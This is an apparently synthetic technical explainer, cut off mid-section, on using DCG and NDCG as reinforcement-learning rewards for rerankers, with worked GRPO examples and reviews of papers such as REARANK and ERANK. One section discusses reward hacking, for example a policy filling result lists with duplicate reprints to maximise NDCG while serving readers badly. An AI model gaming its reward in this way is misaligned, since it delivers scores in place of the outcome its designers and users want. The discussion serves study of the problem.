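# DCG and NDCG as reinforcement-learning rewards: what they reward and where they part from the goal

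## How DCG and NDCG score a list and become a reward

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) measures the quality of a ranked list, such as a page of search results. It adds up credit for the relevant items and gives more credit to those near the top. Its normalised form, NDCG, divides that sum by the highest sum possible for the same query, so a perfect list scores 1. Researchers in information retrieval (the study of search systems) devised both measures to compare search engines, and search and recommendation teams still use them for that.

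The same scores now also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a number for each output it produces and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high numbers. The output may be a new order for search results, a list of films, a list of possible diagnoses, or even a search query, which gets the score of the results it retrieves. Training requires more of the score than evaluation does. Someone comparing two finished search engines only needs NDCG to be higher for the better one. A training run generates many thousands of lists and pushes the model toward those that score well, including lists that nobody had in mind when choosing the formula.

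### From grades to a score

DCG and NDCG are computed from relevance grades. Human judges grade each item's relevance to a query, say from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, based their measures on such grades because the usual practice was cruder. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose shared test collections researchers used to compare search engines, counted a document as relevant if a single sentence in it bore on the request. An engine that found excellent documents could therefore score no better than one that found barely passable ones.

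They start by replacing each document in the list with its grade and adding the grades up from the top. If a list begins 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, its cumulated gain at rank 7 is 11. That sum is the same whatever the order of the seven documents, so it needs a discount for position. Their reason for the discount was that users are less likely to look at a document the further down it sits. They thought dividing each grade by its rank was too harsh, since some users do keep reading, so they divided by the logarithm of the rank instead. With base 2, a document at rank 1,024 still keeps a tenth of its grade.

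The form in common use today is

DCG@k = Σ gain(i) / log2(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

where gain(i) is the credit for the grade of the item at rank i. Rank 1 gets full credit, rank 2 gets 63% of it, rank 3 gets half and rank 10 gets 29%. The "+ 1" is a small departure from the 2002 version. There the divisor was the logarithm of the rank itself, which is zero at rank 1, so the discount only began once the rank reached the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the first two ranks both earned full credit, and swapping the top two documents cost nothing.

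The gain can take more than one form. Linear gain is the grade itself. Exponential gain is 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which turns grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 3 and 7. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) used the exponential form in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, which introduced Microsoft's RankNet ranking model. Their judges rated documents from 1 to 5, so a document with the highest rating earned 31 times as much as one with the lowest. Järvelin and Kekäläinen had already tried similarly steep weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100 for their four grades. They acknowledged that putting numbers on degrees of relevance is "inherently quite arbitrary".

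The cutoff k sets how many of the top results count toward the score. Burges and colleagues set it at 15, slightly more results than most users first saw. An item at rank 16 then adds nothing to the score, however good it is.

The last step is normalisation. Some queries have dozens of excellent answers and some have one mediocre one, so raw DCG values are hard to compare between queries. The ideal DCG is the DCG@k of the best possible order, with the judged items sorted from the highest grade to the lowest, and

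NDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG.

If a query has no relevant items, the ideal DCG is zero and the ratio is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a convention. Järvelin and Kekäläinen computed the ideal from every relevant document the judges knew of for the topic, not only those the engine had returned. If the ideal were computed from the returned items alone, NDCG would not penalize an engine for missing the best document.

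The logarithmic discount is a convention. DCG's inventors proposed it as a smooth curve with an adjustable base, where base 2 stood for an impatient searcher and base 10 for a patient one. In the modern NDCG formula the base no longer matters, because it cancels in the division. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gave the logarithm more theoretical support by proving that, on large enough datasets, NDCG with this discount consistently tells apart any two substantially different ranking functions. The same is true of other discounts that fall more slowly than 1/rank, so the proof does not single out the logarithm. The paper also shows that, without a cutoff and with items drawn at random from a fixed population, NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking function, good or bad, as the list grows. Differences between rankers remain but become very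 small, so a high NDCG on a very long list means little on its own.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is a simpler metric used when only the first correct answer matters. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item, and MRR is its average over queries. The first correct answer scores 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2 and 0.25 at rank 4, whereas NDCG with a single relevant item gives 1, 0.63 and 0.43. MRR therefore falls more sharply when the first correct item slips from first place, and items after it don't affect the score.

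### A worked example

Suppose a search engine returns a query's four judged items with grades 3, 2, 0, 1, in that order. The only mistake is in the last two positions, where an irrelevant item ranks above a marginally relevant one.

| Rank | Grade | Discount | Credit, linear gain | Credit, exponential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 7.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.631 | 1.262 | 1.893 |
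| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| DCG@4 | | | 4.693 | 9.323 |
| Ideal DCG | | | 4.762 | 9.393 |
| NDCG@4 | | | 0.985 | 0.993 |

The ideal order is 3, 2, 1, 0. Exponential gain is the more forgiving here, since the mistake involves only low grades.

With linear gain, these four items score 0.614 even in the worst possible order (0, 1, 2, 3), which is the exact reverse of the ideal. The score also depends on items that are not in the list. If the judges knew of a fifth item with grade 3 that the engine had failed to return, the ideal DCG would rise to 6.323, and the score of the engine's list would drop from 0.985 to 0.742.

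### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning the model in training is the policy, and the useful way to see it is as a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x. Here x might be a query and y an ordered list. One output sampled from the policy during training is a rollout. The reward R(x, y) is the NDCG of that rollout, and training tries to raise the average reward. The standard way to do it is the policy gradient:

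∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J(θ) is the average reward, θ is the model's parameters, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to output y, and E is an average over rollouts. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A rollout that scores above the baseline b pushes the parameters in that direction, and one that scores below it pushes them the opposite way. As long as the baseline does not depend on y, it reduces the noise without changing the average direction.

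The reward enters this formula as a plain number, so nobody has to differentiate it. This is useful for ranking metrics. When a model gives each document a numerical score and sorts by it, a slight change in one score usually leaves the order and NDCG unchanged, so the derivative is zero. If the score changes enough for two documents to swap places, NDCG jumps. Because NDCG is flat between these jumps, ordinary gradient descent can't optimize it.

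Burges and colleagues avoided this problem by training RankNet on a different quantity, the probability of putting each pair of documents in the right order. Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet* describes how training put a lot of effort into pairs far down the list, while the team judged the model by NDCG, which depends mostly on the top few results. Later methods construct approximate gradients for the metric. The policy gradient optimizes average NDCG directly, even when a search engine or some other program stands between the model's output and the score. But it needs many rollouts, because each one is a noisy sample, and it can only learn from outputs that the policy produces.

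Much recent work uses a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training a language model on mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to supply the baseline. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of rollouts for the same input (64 per question in DeepSeekMath) and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i, meaning how much better it did than its baseline, is

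A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take four rollouts for the query in the example above, with linear gain. Their mean score is 0.880 and the standard deviation is 0.157.

| Grades in ranked order | NDCG@4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.000 | +0.76 |
| 3, 2, 0, 1 | 0.985 | +0.67 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0.922 | +0.27 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.614 | −1.70 |

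Training makes the first three lists more likely and the upside-down one less likely. When a language model writes the list as text, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. The position discount therefore affects the score of the whole list but does not divide the credit among its items. In the second list, the misplaced items at the bottom get the same positive advantage as the well-placed ones at the top.

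If NDCG is the only reward and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, training on NDCG gives the same advantages as training on raw DCG. The ideal DCG is constant for any one query, so dividing every reward in the group by it scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels out of the advantage. Dividing by the ideal DCG does change the advantages when developers add other terms to the reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting, or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

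### Where training can depart from the goal

The intended objective of such a system's designers is a satisfied searcher or a correct diagnosis, and the score is a proxy for it. The score can differ from the objective because of the labels, the metric or the training algorithm, and each cause has different remedies.

The labels may not reflect the goal. Judges disagree about relevance. For the 2002 study, six students regraded 2,772 documents that the official TREC assessors had marked relevant, and found a quarter of them irrelevant. Many items also have no label. In the RankNet test data, only about 1% of the documents had one. Burges and colleagues counted the rest as grade 0, though they knew that some were probably highly relevant, so a ranker lost points for putting such a document on top. Even accurate grades miss redundancy because judges grade each document separately, which is one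 of several limits Järvelin and Kekäläinen listed for their own measures. Five near-copies of one excellent article all get a 3, although a reader has little use for the second and none for the fifth.

Even when the labels are accurate, the metric may weight them wrongly. In *Learning the Gain Values and Discount Factors of Discounted Cumulative Gains*, Zhou, Zha and colleagues showed that with only two grades, any gains that put relevant above irrelevant order all lists the same way, but with three or more grades, the order can depend on the gains. For example, with a cutoff of 2, a list with grades 2 and 1 scores higher than a list with grades 0 and 3 under linear gain (2.63 against 1.89) but lower under exponential gain (3.63 against 4.42). They also shuffled ten documents with five different grades and compared pairs of the resulting lists. Even when exponential gain put one list a full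 point of DCG ahead, linear gain gave the same order only about 80% of the time.

The discount can also change which system ranks first. In the 2002 comparison of five search systems on 20 topics, one system came first under all three sets of gains without a discount, and another came first under all three with one, though the difference between those two systems was not statistically significant. These results don't show which weights are right, because that depends on what users value and how far down the list they read. The score is therefore at best an estimate of how real users would respond.

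The training algorithm may change what the metric rewards. If a second GRPO group has three perfect rollouts and one with grades 3, 2, 0, 1, the flawed list scores 0.985, only 0.015 below the others. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the flawed list gets an advantage of −1.73, slightly worse than the −1.70 of the upside-down list in the first group. The two lists are penalized about equally, even though one has a nearly perfect NDCG and the other has the lowest possible.

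Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this effect in GRPO as a bias toward questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. They found a second bias, which arises because GRPO divides by the length of each response. A long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so a policy can drift toward long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, and in their experiments with a small model on mathematics problems, incorrect answers became much shorter. The same drift toward long wrong answers could occur in a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a ranked list.

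For rewards that are simply right or wrong, the size of the distortion is known. If p is the policy's chance of success on a question, plain policy gradient training raises the average of p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work through the consequences of an earlier finding that GRPO with large groups raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05, so a small improvement counts more than twice as much on the harder question. NDCG takes many values between 0 and 1, so the exact curve does not carry over, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation still gives some queries more weight than others. A designer might well want this, since GRPO made progress on the hardest questions in a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, while Dr. GRPO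 stalled on them. But the objective is no longer average NDCG, and someone who reads only the reward function would not know that.

### Reward hacking and its neighbours

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward, which represents what people want. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores better than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms leaves more of the house clean. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible for a robot that follows a fixed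 plan.

This standard is very strict. The paper proves that, when the comparison includes all policies that choose at random among several outputs, as a policy that samples varied rollouts does, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two order all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any NDCG reward is therefore hackable in this sense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more selective definition. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In everyday use, reward hacking more loosely means scoring highly on the reward in a way that fails the intended objective, whether or not there was a decent policy to begin with.

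The term "reward hacking" describes what a trained policy does, which separates it from reward misspecification. For a news search query, for example, judges might give grade 3 to five reprints of the same agency story and to several independent reports. A list of the five reprints then has an NDCG@5 of 1. The reward is misspecified even before any training, because it gives the maximum score to a list that serves the reader badly. Reward hacking occurs if training then produces a policy that fills its lists with reprints.

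A failure to explore looks different because the reward stays low. Suppose that, for some query, the policy gets a relevant item into the top five in only one rollout out of twenty. In a group of eight rollouts, all eight then have a 66% chance of scoring zero together. When the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, so the query produces no update. Bay and Yearick put the share of such uninformative groups at 44% for a large set of mathematics problems with groups of eight. A graded score like NDCG makes exact ties rarer, but lists with no relevant items still tie at zero. In such cases the reward is correct, and changing its formula would be the wrong fix.

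In practice, one problem can hide another. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept climbing. A policy that explores poorly may never find the list of reprints, and its designers may conclude that their reward is sound when the training has not been strong enough to expose its flaws. Because the reward rises both when the policy gets better and when it starts to exploit flaws in the reward, telling the two apart takes a second measurement that is closer to the goal and kept out of training.

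## Reordering a fixed set of search results

Many search systems work in two stages. A fast program, often the keyword-matching method BM25, picks about a hundred candidate passages from the whole collection. A slower model, the reranker, then puts them in a better order. When the reranker is the policy, it outputs a permutation of those passages. It can't fetch a passage that the first stage missed, and it writes nothing that the searcher will read.

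Reranking is the most constrained use of an NDCG reward because the grades and the ideal DCG stay the same whatever the policy does. The policy can raise its score only by moving passages with higher grades up the list. The results can still be poor when the score is high, since near-copies of one good passage may fill the top places, or a passage on the right subject may not help in writing an answer. But these problems come from the grades. Reranking shows most clearly how well a policy learns from one number per list, and how much of that number still matters after the training algorithm has processed it.

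### Learning from one number per list

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to ranking well before language models became common in ranking. In one approach, the policy fills the list from the top, one document at a time, and earns a reward at each step, such as the discounted gain of the document it has just placed. In another, it produces a complete list and earns a single reward for the whole list.

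The usual policy for complete lists is the Plackett–Luce model. A neural network gives each document a score s, and the policy draws the first document with probability proportional to e^s. It then draws from the remaining documents in the same way until all are ranked. If three documents have e^s equal to 4, 2 and 1, the order from highest to lowest score has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38, and the reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.05. These probabilities change smoothly with the scores, as the policy gradient requires.

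One number per list carries much less information than a grade for every document. To measure the effect of this difference, Xu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning To Rank With Coarse-grained Labels*, trained rankers with four reinforcement learning algorithms, using only the NDCG of each list as the reward, and compared them with networks that learned from the individual grades. They used Yahoo data with about 23 documents per query and Microsoft data with about 123.

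| Training method | Yahoo, training NDCG@10 | Yahoo, test NDCG@10 | Microsoft, test NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaRank (individual grades) | 0.873 | 0.742 | 0.421 |
| PG Rank | 0.830 | 0.725 | 0.240 |
| DDPG | 0.791 | 0.670 | 0.207 |
| BCQ | 0.761 | 0.570 | 0.215 |
| REINFORCE | 0.781 | 0.555 | 0.257 |

PG Rank, the plain policy gradient with a Plackett–Luce policy, nearly matched LambdaRank on the Yahoo data but fell far behind on the Microsoft data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Microsoft data's larger pool of documents, weaker features and fewer queries may explain this. They also warn that reinforcement learning generalises badly, with performance falling by about 20% from training to test, compared with 10% for the ordinary networks. Their own figures don't support this for PG Rank, which lost less between training and test on the Yahoo data (0.105) than LambdaRank did (0.131).

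Another possible reason for the poor Microsoft result is that Xu and colleagues left the baseline out of PG Rank. Without a baseline, training raises the probability of every sampled list with a positive NDCG, and the policy has to learn from small differences between large increases.

*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm this can do. It trains rankers on a larger Microsoft dataset and an Italian one, with and without baselines, and compares two ways of assigning credit. In the whole-list version, the list's score reinforces every placement in it, so an excellent document at rank 1 also adds credit to the placements of poor documents below it. In the placement version, the credit for a document reinforces only the choices made at its own rank and above.

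Without baselines, the whole-list version was the worst of the policy-gradient methods tested, and the placement version did much better. Adding a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average score of the other sampled lists from each score, greatly improved both versions and nearly eliminated the gap between them. With ten sampled lists per query, the two versions reached an NDCG@10 of 0.4778 and 0.4780 on the Microsoft data.

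This is reassuring for GRPO, which also gives one advantage to the whole output. Bay and Yearick show that, for a group of G rollouts, subtracting the group mean from a reward gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the leave-one-out baseline, which is the average of the other rewards. However, the rankers in these experiments were small networks that scored documents from numerical features. A language model that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before its list makes many more choices that must share the credit.

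Oosterhuis and colleagues also propose a method based on exposure. A document's exposure is its average position discount over all the lists the policy might produce. Average DCG is the sum of each document's exposure times its gain, and a designer can replace that sum with another objective, such as a measure of whether equally relevant documents get equal exposure. With 100 sampled lists per query, this method reached 0.4815 on the Microsoft data, against 0.4788 for the placement version. While preparing the final version of the paper, they found a mistake in the gradient, which neglected the possibility that a document does not make the top ten. They published a corrected formula but had no time to repeat the experiments, so the small lead comes from the faulty version. The whole-list and placement results don't depend on that formula.

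### REARANK

In more recent systems, a language model reads the passages themselves. *REARANK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model receives a query and 20 numbered passages, writes out some reasoning, and then lists the passage numbers in their new order.

Human grades are expensive, and the team had them for only 179 queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. To get more training examples from these grades, they made 50 random draws of 20 passages from BM25's top 100 for each query. Each draw is a new reordering problem that can be scored with the existing grades. They removed draws with no relevant passage or with a very low NDCG. They report 12,000 training examples, but 50 draws for each of 179 queries would give only 8,950, even before any were removed.

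The main part of the reward is NDCG@10 with linear gain, rescaled into a relative improvement:

r_rank = (NDCG of the new order − NDCG of the starting order) / (best possible NDCG − NDCG of the starting order)

The best possible NDCG here is the highest score that any ordering of these 20 passages can reach. It can be well below 1, because the random draw may have missed the query's best passages. Suppose the starting order scores 0.50 and the best possible order scores 0.70. An order that scores 0.60 then earns a reward of 0.5, since it closes half the gap. The best order earns 1 and the unchanged order earns 0. The rescaling thus measures the policy only on what it controls. But the reward has no lower limit. If the starting order scores 0.68, the best possible score is still 0.70, and the policy lowers the score to 0.50, the reward is −9. If the starting order is already the best, the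 formula divides by zero.

The other parts of the reward concern format. The model earns 1 for marking off its reasoning and its answer with the right tags, and another 1 for writing the answer as a proper list of passage numbers. The total is

r = 0.8 × r_rank + 0.1 × tags + 0.1 × list format.

Training took about 160 steps with 32 rollouts per example, and had no preliminary stage of imitating good answers.

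In use, REARANK sorts 100 passages by ranking 20 at a time. It starts with the last 20 and works upward in steps of ten, so the ten best passages of each window are ranked again in the next. NDCG@10 only partly suits this procedure, because it always gives credit for the order of the top ten passages. Until the last window, it matters which ten passages rank highest, but their order hardly matters.

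The scores in the next table are NDCG@10 times 100. The TREC columns cover web search questions similar to the training data, BEIR covers other subjects, and BRIGHT has queries where finding the right passage takes reasoning.

| Reranker | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, no reranking | 50.6 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 68.3 | 62.7 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
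| Rank-R1-7B | 72.7 | 68.5 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| REARANK-7B | 74.2 | 70.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.6 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 16.8 |

REARANK improved on its starting model in every column, although it scored 2.2 points lower on one medical dataset in BEIR. The improvement seems to depend on the reward and not only on the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model to imitate the best order for each of the 12,000 examples, it gained about a point on TREC and lost a little on BRIGHT.

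The comparison between REARANK and Rank-R1 bears on whether a graded reward is worth having. Both start from the same Qwen model and use reinforcement learning, but Rank-R1's reward is 1 for picking the most relevant passage and 0 otherwise. Rank-R1 trained on 72,000 queries and still did worse than REARANK. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli, 2026) later tested both models on 869 queries with instructions about what to look for, and Rank-R1 scored 0.734 to REARANK's 0.732. That difference is tiny, and the two systems differ in more than their rewards, so these results don't settle whether the graded reward helps.

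Their own reranker scored 0.767 with only 1 billion parameters. They also trained it with GRPO, on NDCG@6, but a larger teacher model supplied the relevance values instead of human judges. Unlike the other two, it had trained on queries with instructions. A version trained to imitate the teacher's scores on fixed examples did about equally well on queries like those in training but 4.6 points worse on the 869 new ones, which suggests that scoring a model's own rankings during training helps it handle unfamiliar queries.

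### What GRPO does to normalisation

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler versions of their ranking reward. The TREC column here averages the two years.

| Ranking reward | TREC | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 as it stands | 70.9 | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| Difference from the starting order | 71.5 | 54.0 | 17.2 |
| Relative improvement | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |

They attribute the weaker result for plain NDCG to its high variance, and suggest that the difference reward is too small to give a strong signal. Neither explanation fits well with how GRPO works.

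The ideal DCG cancels out of GRPO's advantages, as noted earlier, and so does any other positive rescaling or shift that is the same for the whole group. Take a group with mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, and replace every reward R by aR + c, where a is positive. The mean becomes aμ + c and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The new advantage is

(aR + c − aμ − c) / (aσ) = (R − μ) / σ,

which is the old one. The shift c disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the scale a disappears when it divides by the standard deviation. *Shop-R1* (2025), a study of simulated online shoppers, gives the same short proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms it numerically on stored model responses.

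Each of the usual ways to normalise NDCG within a query has this form:

| Reward | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| DCG divided by the ideal DCG | 1 / ideal DCG | 0 |
| NDCG minus the starting NDCG | 1 | − start |
| Relative improvement | 1 / (best − start) | − start / (best − start) |

If the ranking reward were the only reward, all three versions of REARANK would therefore get exactly the same advantages from the same rollouts. Plain NDCG does vary a lot from query to query, but GRPO compares rollouts only within a query. The difference reward is small, but GRPO rescales it to standard size. (This assumes that GRPO standardises within each query's group, as Zhang and colleagues say it does, although they also once refer to the rewards in the formula as "batch rewards".)

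The format rewards can explain part of the reported differences. They can make relative improvement behave differently from the other two rewards, because the factor a changes the size of the ranking reward but not of the format rewards. But plain NDCG and the difference reward differ only by a constant shift, which cancels even when other rewards are added. These two could have different effects only if the shift did not apply to some outputs. That could happen if the program gives every unreadable answer a ranking reward of zero. An unreadable answer would then earn much less than an unchanged list under plain NDCG, but the same ranking reward as an unchanged list under the difference reward. The other possible explanation is chance. The table gives one figure per version and no spread over repeated runs, and gaps of half a point to a point may be no larger than the variation between two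 runs of the same program.

The training curves don't show which reward gives better guidance either, because the two rewards are on different scales. Relative improvement rose to about 0.8 within 100 steps, while the difference reward levelled off near 0.15, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that relative improvement gives better guidance. But if the starting orders were on average about 0.19 below the best possible, the same policy would score roughly 0.8 on relative improvement and 0.15 on the difference reward.

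### When normalisation matters after all

Format rewards are the most common exception. Suppose again that the starting order scores 0.50 and the best possible order 0.70, and that GRPO compares two rollouts. Rollout A has the correct format and an NDCG of 0.60. Rollout B finds the best order, which scores 0.70, but loses 0.1 for leaving out the reasoning tags.

| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
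| Total with plain NDCG | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.66 |
| Total with relative improvement | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.1 = 0.90 |

Training reinforces the correctly formatted answer with the worse ranking when the reward uses plain NDCG, but the answer with the better ranking when it uses relative improvement. Both rows use the same weights of 0.8 and 0.1, so the weights alone don't determine how much a correct format matters. That also depends on how much room for improvement the query has. When the ranking reward can fall to −9, as in the earlier example, the 0.2 available for format has little effect.

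*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one reward in a sum can reverse which of two outputs GRPO favours. It standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that each reward's scale cancels out again. The issue affects any mixed reward. *GroupRank* (Sun, Long and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a reranker on a combination of NDCG, recall (the share of relevant passages found) and a term for how the model's scores are distributed.

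Normalisation also matters when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. The shift c still cancels, but the scale a now sets the weight of each query. Relative improvement multiplies NDCG differences by 20 for a query whose starting order scores 0.05 below the best order, and by 2 for a query with a gap of 0.50. An equal gain in NDCG therefore counts ten times as much for the query that had less room to improve. Raw DCG gives more weight to queries that have many good passages. The ideal DCG@10 is 1 for a query with a single passage of grade 1 and 13.6 for a query with ten passages of grade 3. Such weights can reverse which of two policies has the better average, as a later case about a video feed shows.

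The cancellation also fails when the ideal DCG depends on the output. A true permutation contains every passage, so its ideal is fixed. But a language model that lists passage numbers can omit some, and a careless program might then compute the ideal from only the passages in the answer. In the earlier example of four items with grades 3, 2, 1 and 0, the order 3, 2, 0, 1 scored 0.985. An answer that names only the passage with grade 1 would score a perfect 1, because a single passage has only one possible order. Against the fixed ideal of 4.762, it would score 0.21. When the ideal is computed from the answer, each rollout has its own divisor, so GRPO can't cancel it and would train the policy to give short, useless answers.

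### Scoring passages one at a time

A reranker can score passages individually instead of writing out a ranked list. The model in *ERANK* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reads a single passage, reasons about it and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 10. A program then sorts the passages by score. Because the model can process many passages at once, it was about six times as fast as REARANK and Rank-R1.

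Scoring passages one at a time complicates the reward, because a single passage's score has no rank. Cai and colleagues took 20 passages per query, sampled five scores for each, and sorted all 100 scores together. A rollout for a relevant passage earned credit for its place among the 100. A rollout for an irrelevant passage got a penalty if it scored above any rollout for a relevant passage. Otherwise it earned up to 1 for staying close to the score the model gave before reinforcement learning. Badly formatted answers got −1.

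The experiments tested two forms of credit for rank, one based on NDCG and one on reciprocal rank. They also tested a reward that ignored rank and measured only how closely each score matched that of a larger teacher model. The model had learned from the teacher's examples before the reinforcement-learning stage.

| Reward | Average | BRIGHT | FollowIR | BEIR (5 sets) | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
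| Before reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 22.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 68.1 |
| Match the teacher's score | 31.1 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 |
| NDCG | 33.8 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 67.6 |
| Reciprocal rank | 33.8 | 22.7 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 68.9 |

Matching the teacher made the model worse on average. Cai and colleagues conclude that rewarding individual scores does not necessarily improve the overall order. The choice of teacher may also have contributed, since the teacher scored only 66.1 on TREC, lower than its student already had.

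The paper favors reciprocal rank over NDCG as the more robust reward, but their averages are equal. The averages also mix different metrics, since FollowIR, which tests whether a reranker obeys instructions, uses a different metric from the other three benchmarks. Perhaps most surprisingly, training on the NDCG reward slightly lowered NDCG@10 on both BRIGHT and TREC. The training reward combines NDCG over a pool of 100 sampled scores with several other terms, so improving it does not necessarily improve the NDCG of an actual list of search results.

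GRPO may also help explain why the two rank-based rewards did about equally well. Suppose the five rollouts for a relevant passage land at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in the pool.

| Rank in the pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Its advantage | +1.82 | +0.20 | −0.33 | −0.60 | −1.09 |
| Logarithmic discount | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
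| Its advantage | +1.78 | +0.25 | −0.29 | −0.58 | −1.16 |

The discounts look quite different, but the advantages are nearly the same after standardisation. Standardisation also cancels the NDCG version's division by the ideal DCG when the passage is relevant. The division still affects the advantages for an irrelevant passage, because it scales only the penalty for ranking too high, not the reward for staying close to the earlier score.

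In ERank, the reward for an answer also depends on the other rollouts' answers. A score of 7 for a relevant passage earns full credit if every other score in the pool is 6 or less, and much less if there are many 8s. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards of this kind, mainly bonuses for giving a different answer from the rest of the group. It finds that dividing by the standard deviation can change the mix of answers that training settles on, in one case moving an answer's share by up to 0.19. With group-dependent rewards, the division can therefore affect the final policy as well as the speed of training.

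### Groups with no gradient

A group whose rollouts all score the same produces no update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the queries behind such groups "zero-variance prompts". In *RLRank*, Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth call the problem a "zero-gradient deadlock". They ran into it when they trained small language models to rerank documents without human labels. Their reward came from a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a document together and estimates relevance.

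Partial rewards broke the deadlock. A 1-billion-parameter model that wrote complete lists then reached an NDCG@10 of 0.854 in 515 training steps, about 3% of a full run. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to compare documents two at a time chose correctly in 76.1% of pairs after 396 steps. The two figures measure different things, but the list approach takes much less computation because it needs one model call per query, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents.

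Partial rewards make sense when the policy fails in every rollout, for instance because a small model can't yet write a valid list. Credit for a nearly valid list then gives it something to learn from. But equal scores can also have causes that a different reward can't fix. If none of the candidate passages is relevant, every order scores zero, and the sensible response is to drop the query, as REARANK's filter does. Without the filter, REARANK's scores fell from 72.0 to 71.3 on TREC and from 17.7 to 16.9 on BRIGHT. Besides wasting computation, such queries may harm training. When the ranking reward is the same for every rollout, any remaining difference comes from the format rewards, and GRPO scales that difference up to full size.

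A policy can also produce the same order every time. This is a real possibility in the training data of Prabhakar and colleagues, where half the queries had three candidates or fewer. Three documents have only six possible orders, and a group has eight rollouts. If the policy gives one order a probability of 0.9, all eight rollouts will be identical 43% of the time. That is harmless when the order is right, but when it is wrong the policy has no better example to learn from. Prabhakar and colleagues add a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which makes identical rollouts less likely. Another common remedy, used in a GRPO variant called DAPO, is to discard groups with equal scores and sample other queries in their place. This saves computation, but the policy still learns nothing from the discarded queries.

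### Small differences count as much as large ones

In the earlier example, GRPO heavily penalised a nearly perfect list because the other three were perfect. In general, if the scores in a group of G rollouts are not all equal, the squared advantages add up to G, whether the NDCG values range from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.900 to 0.902.

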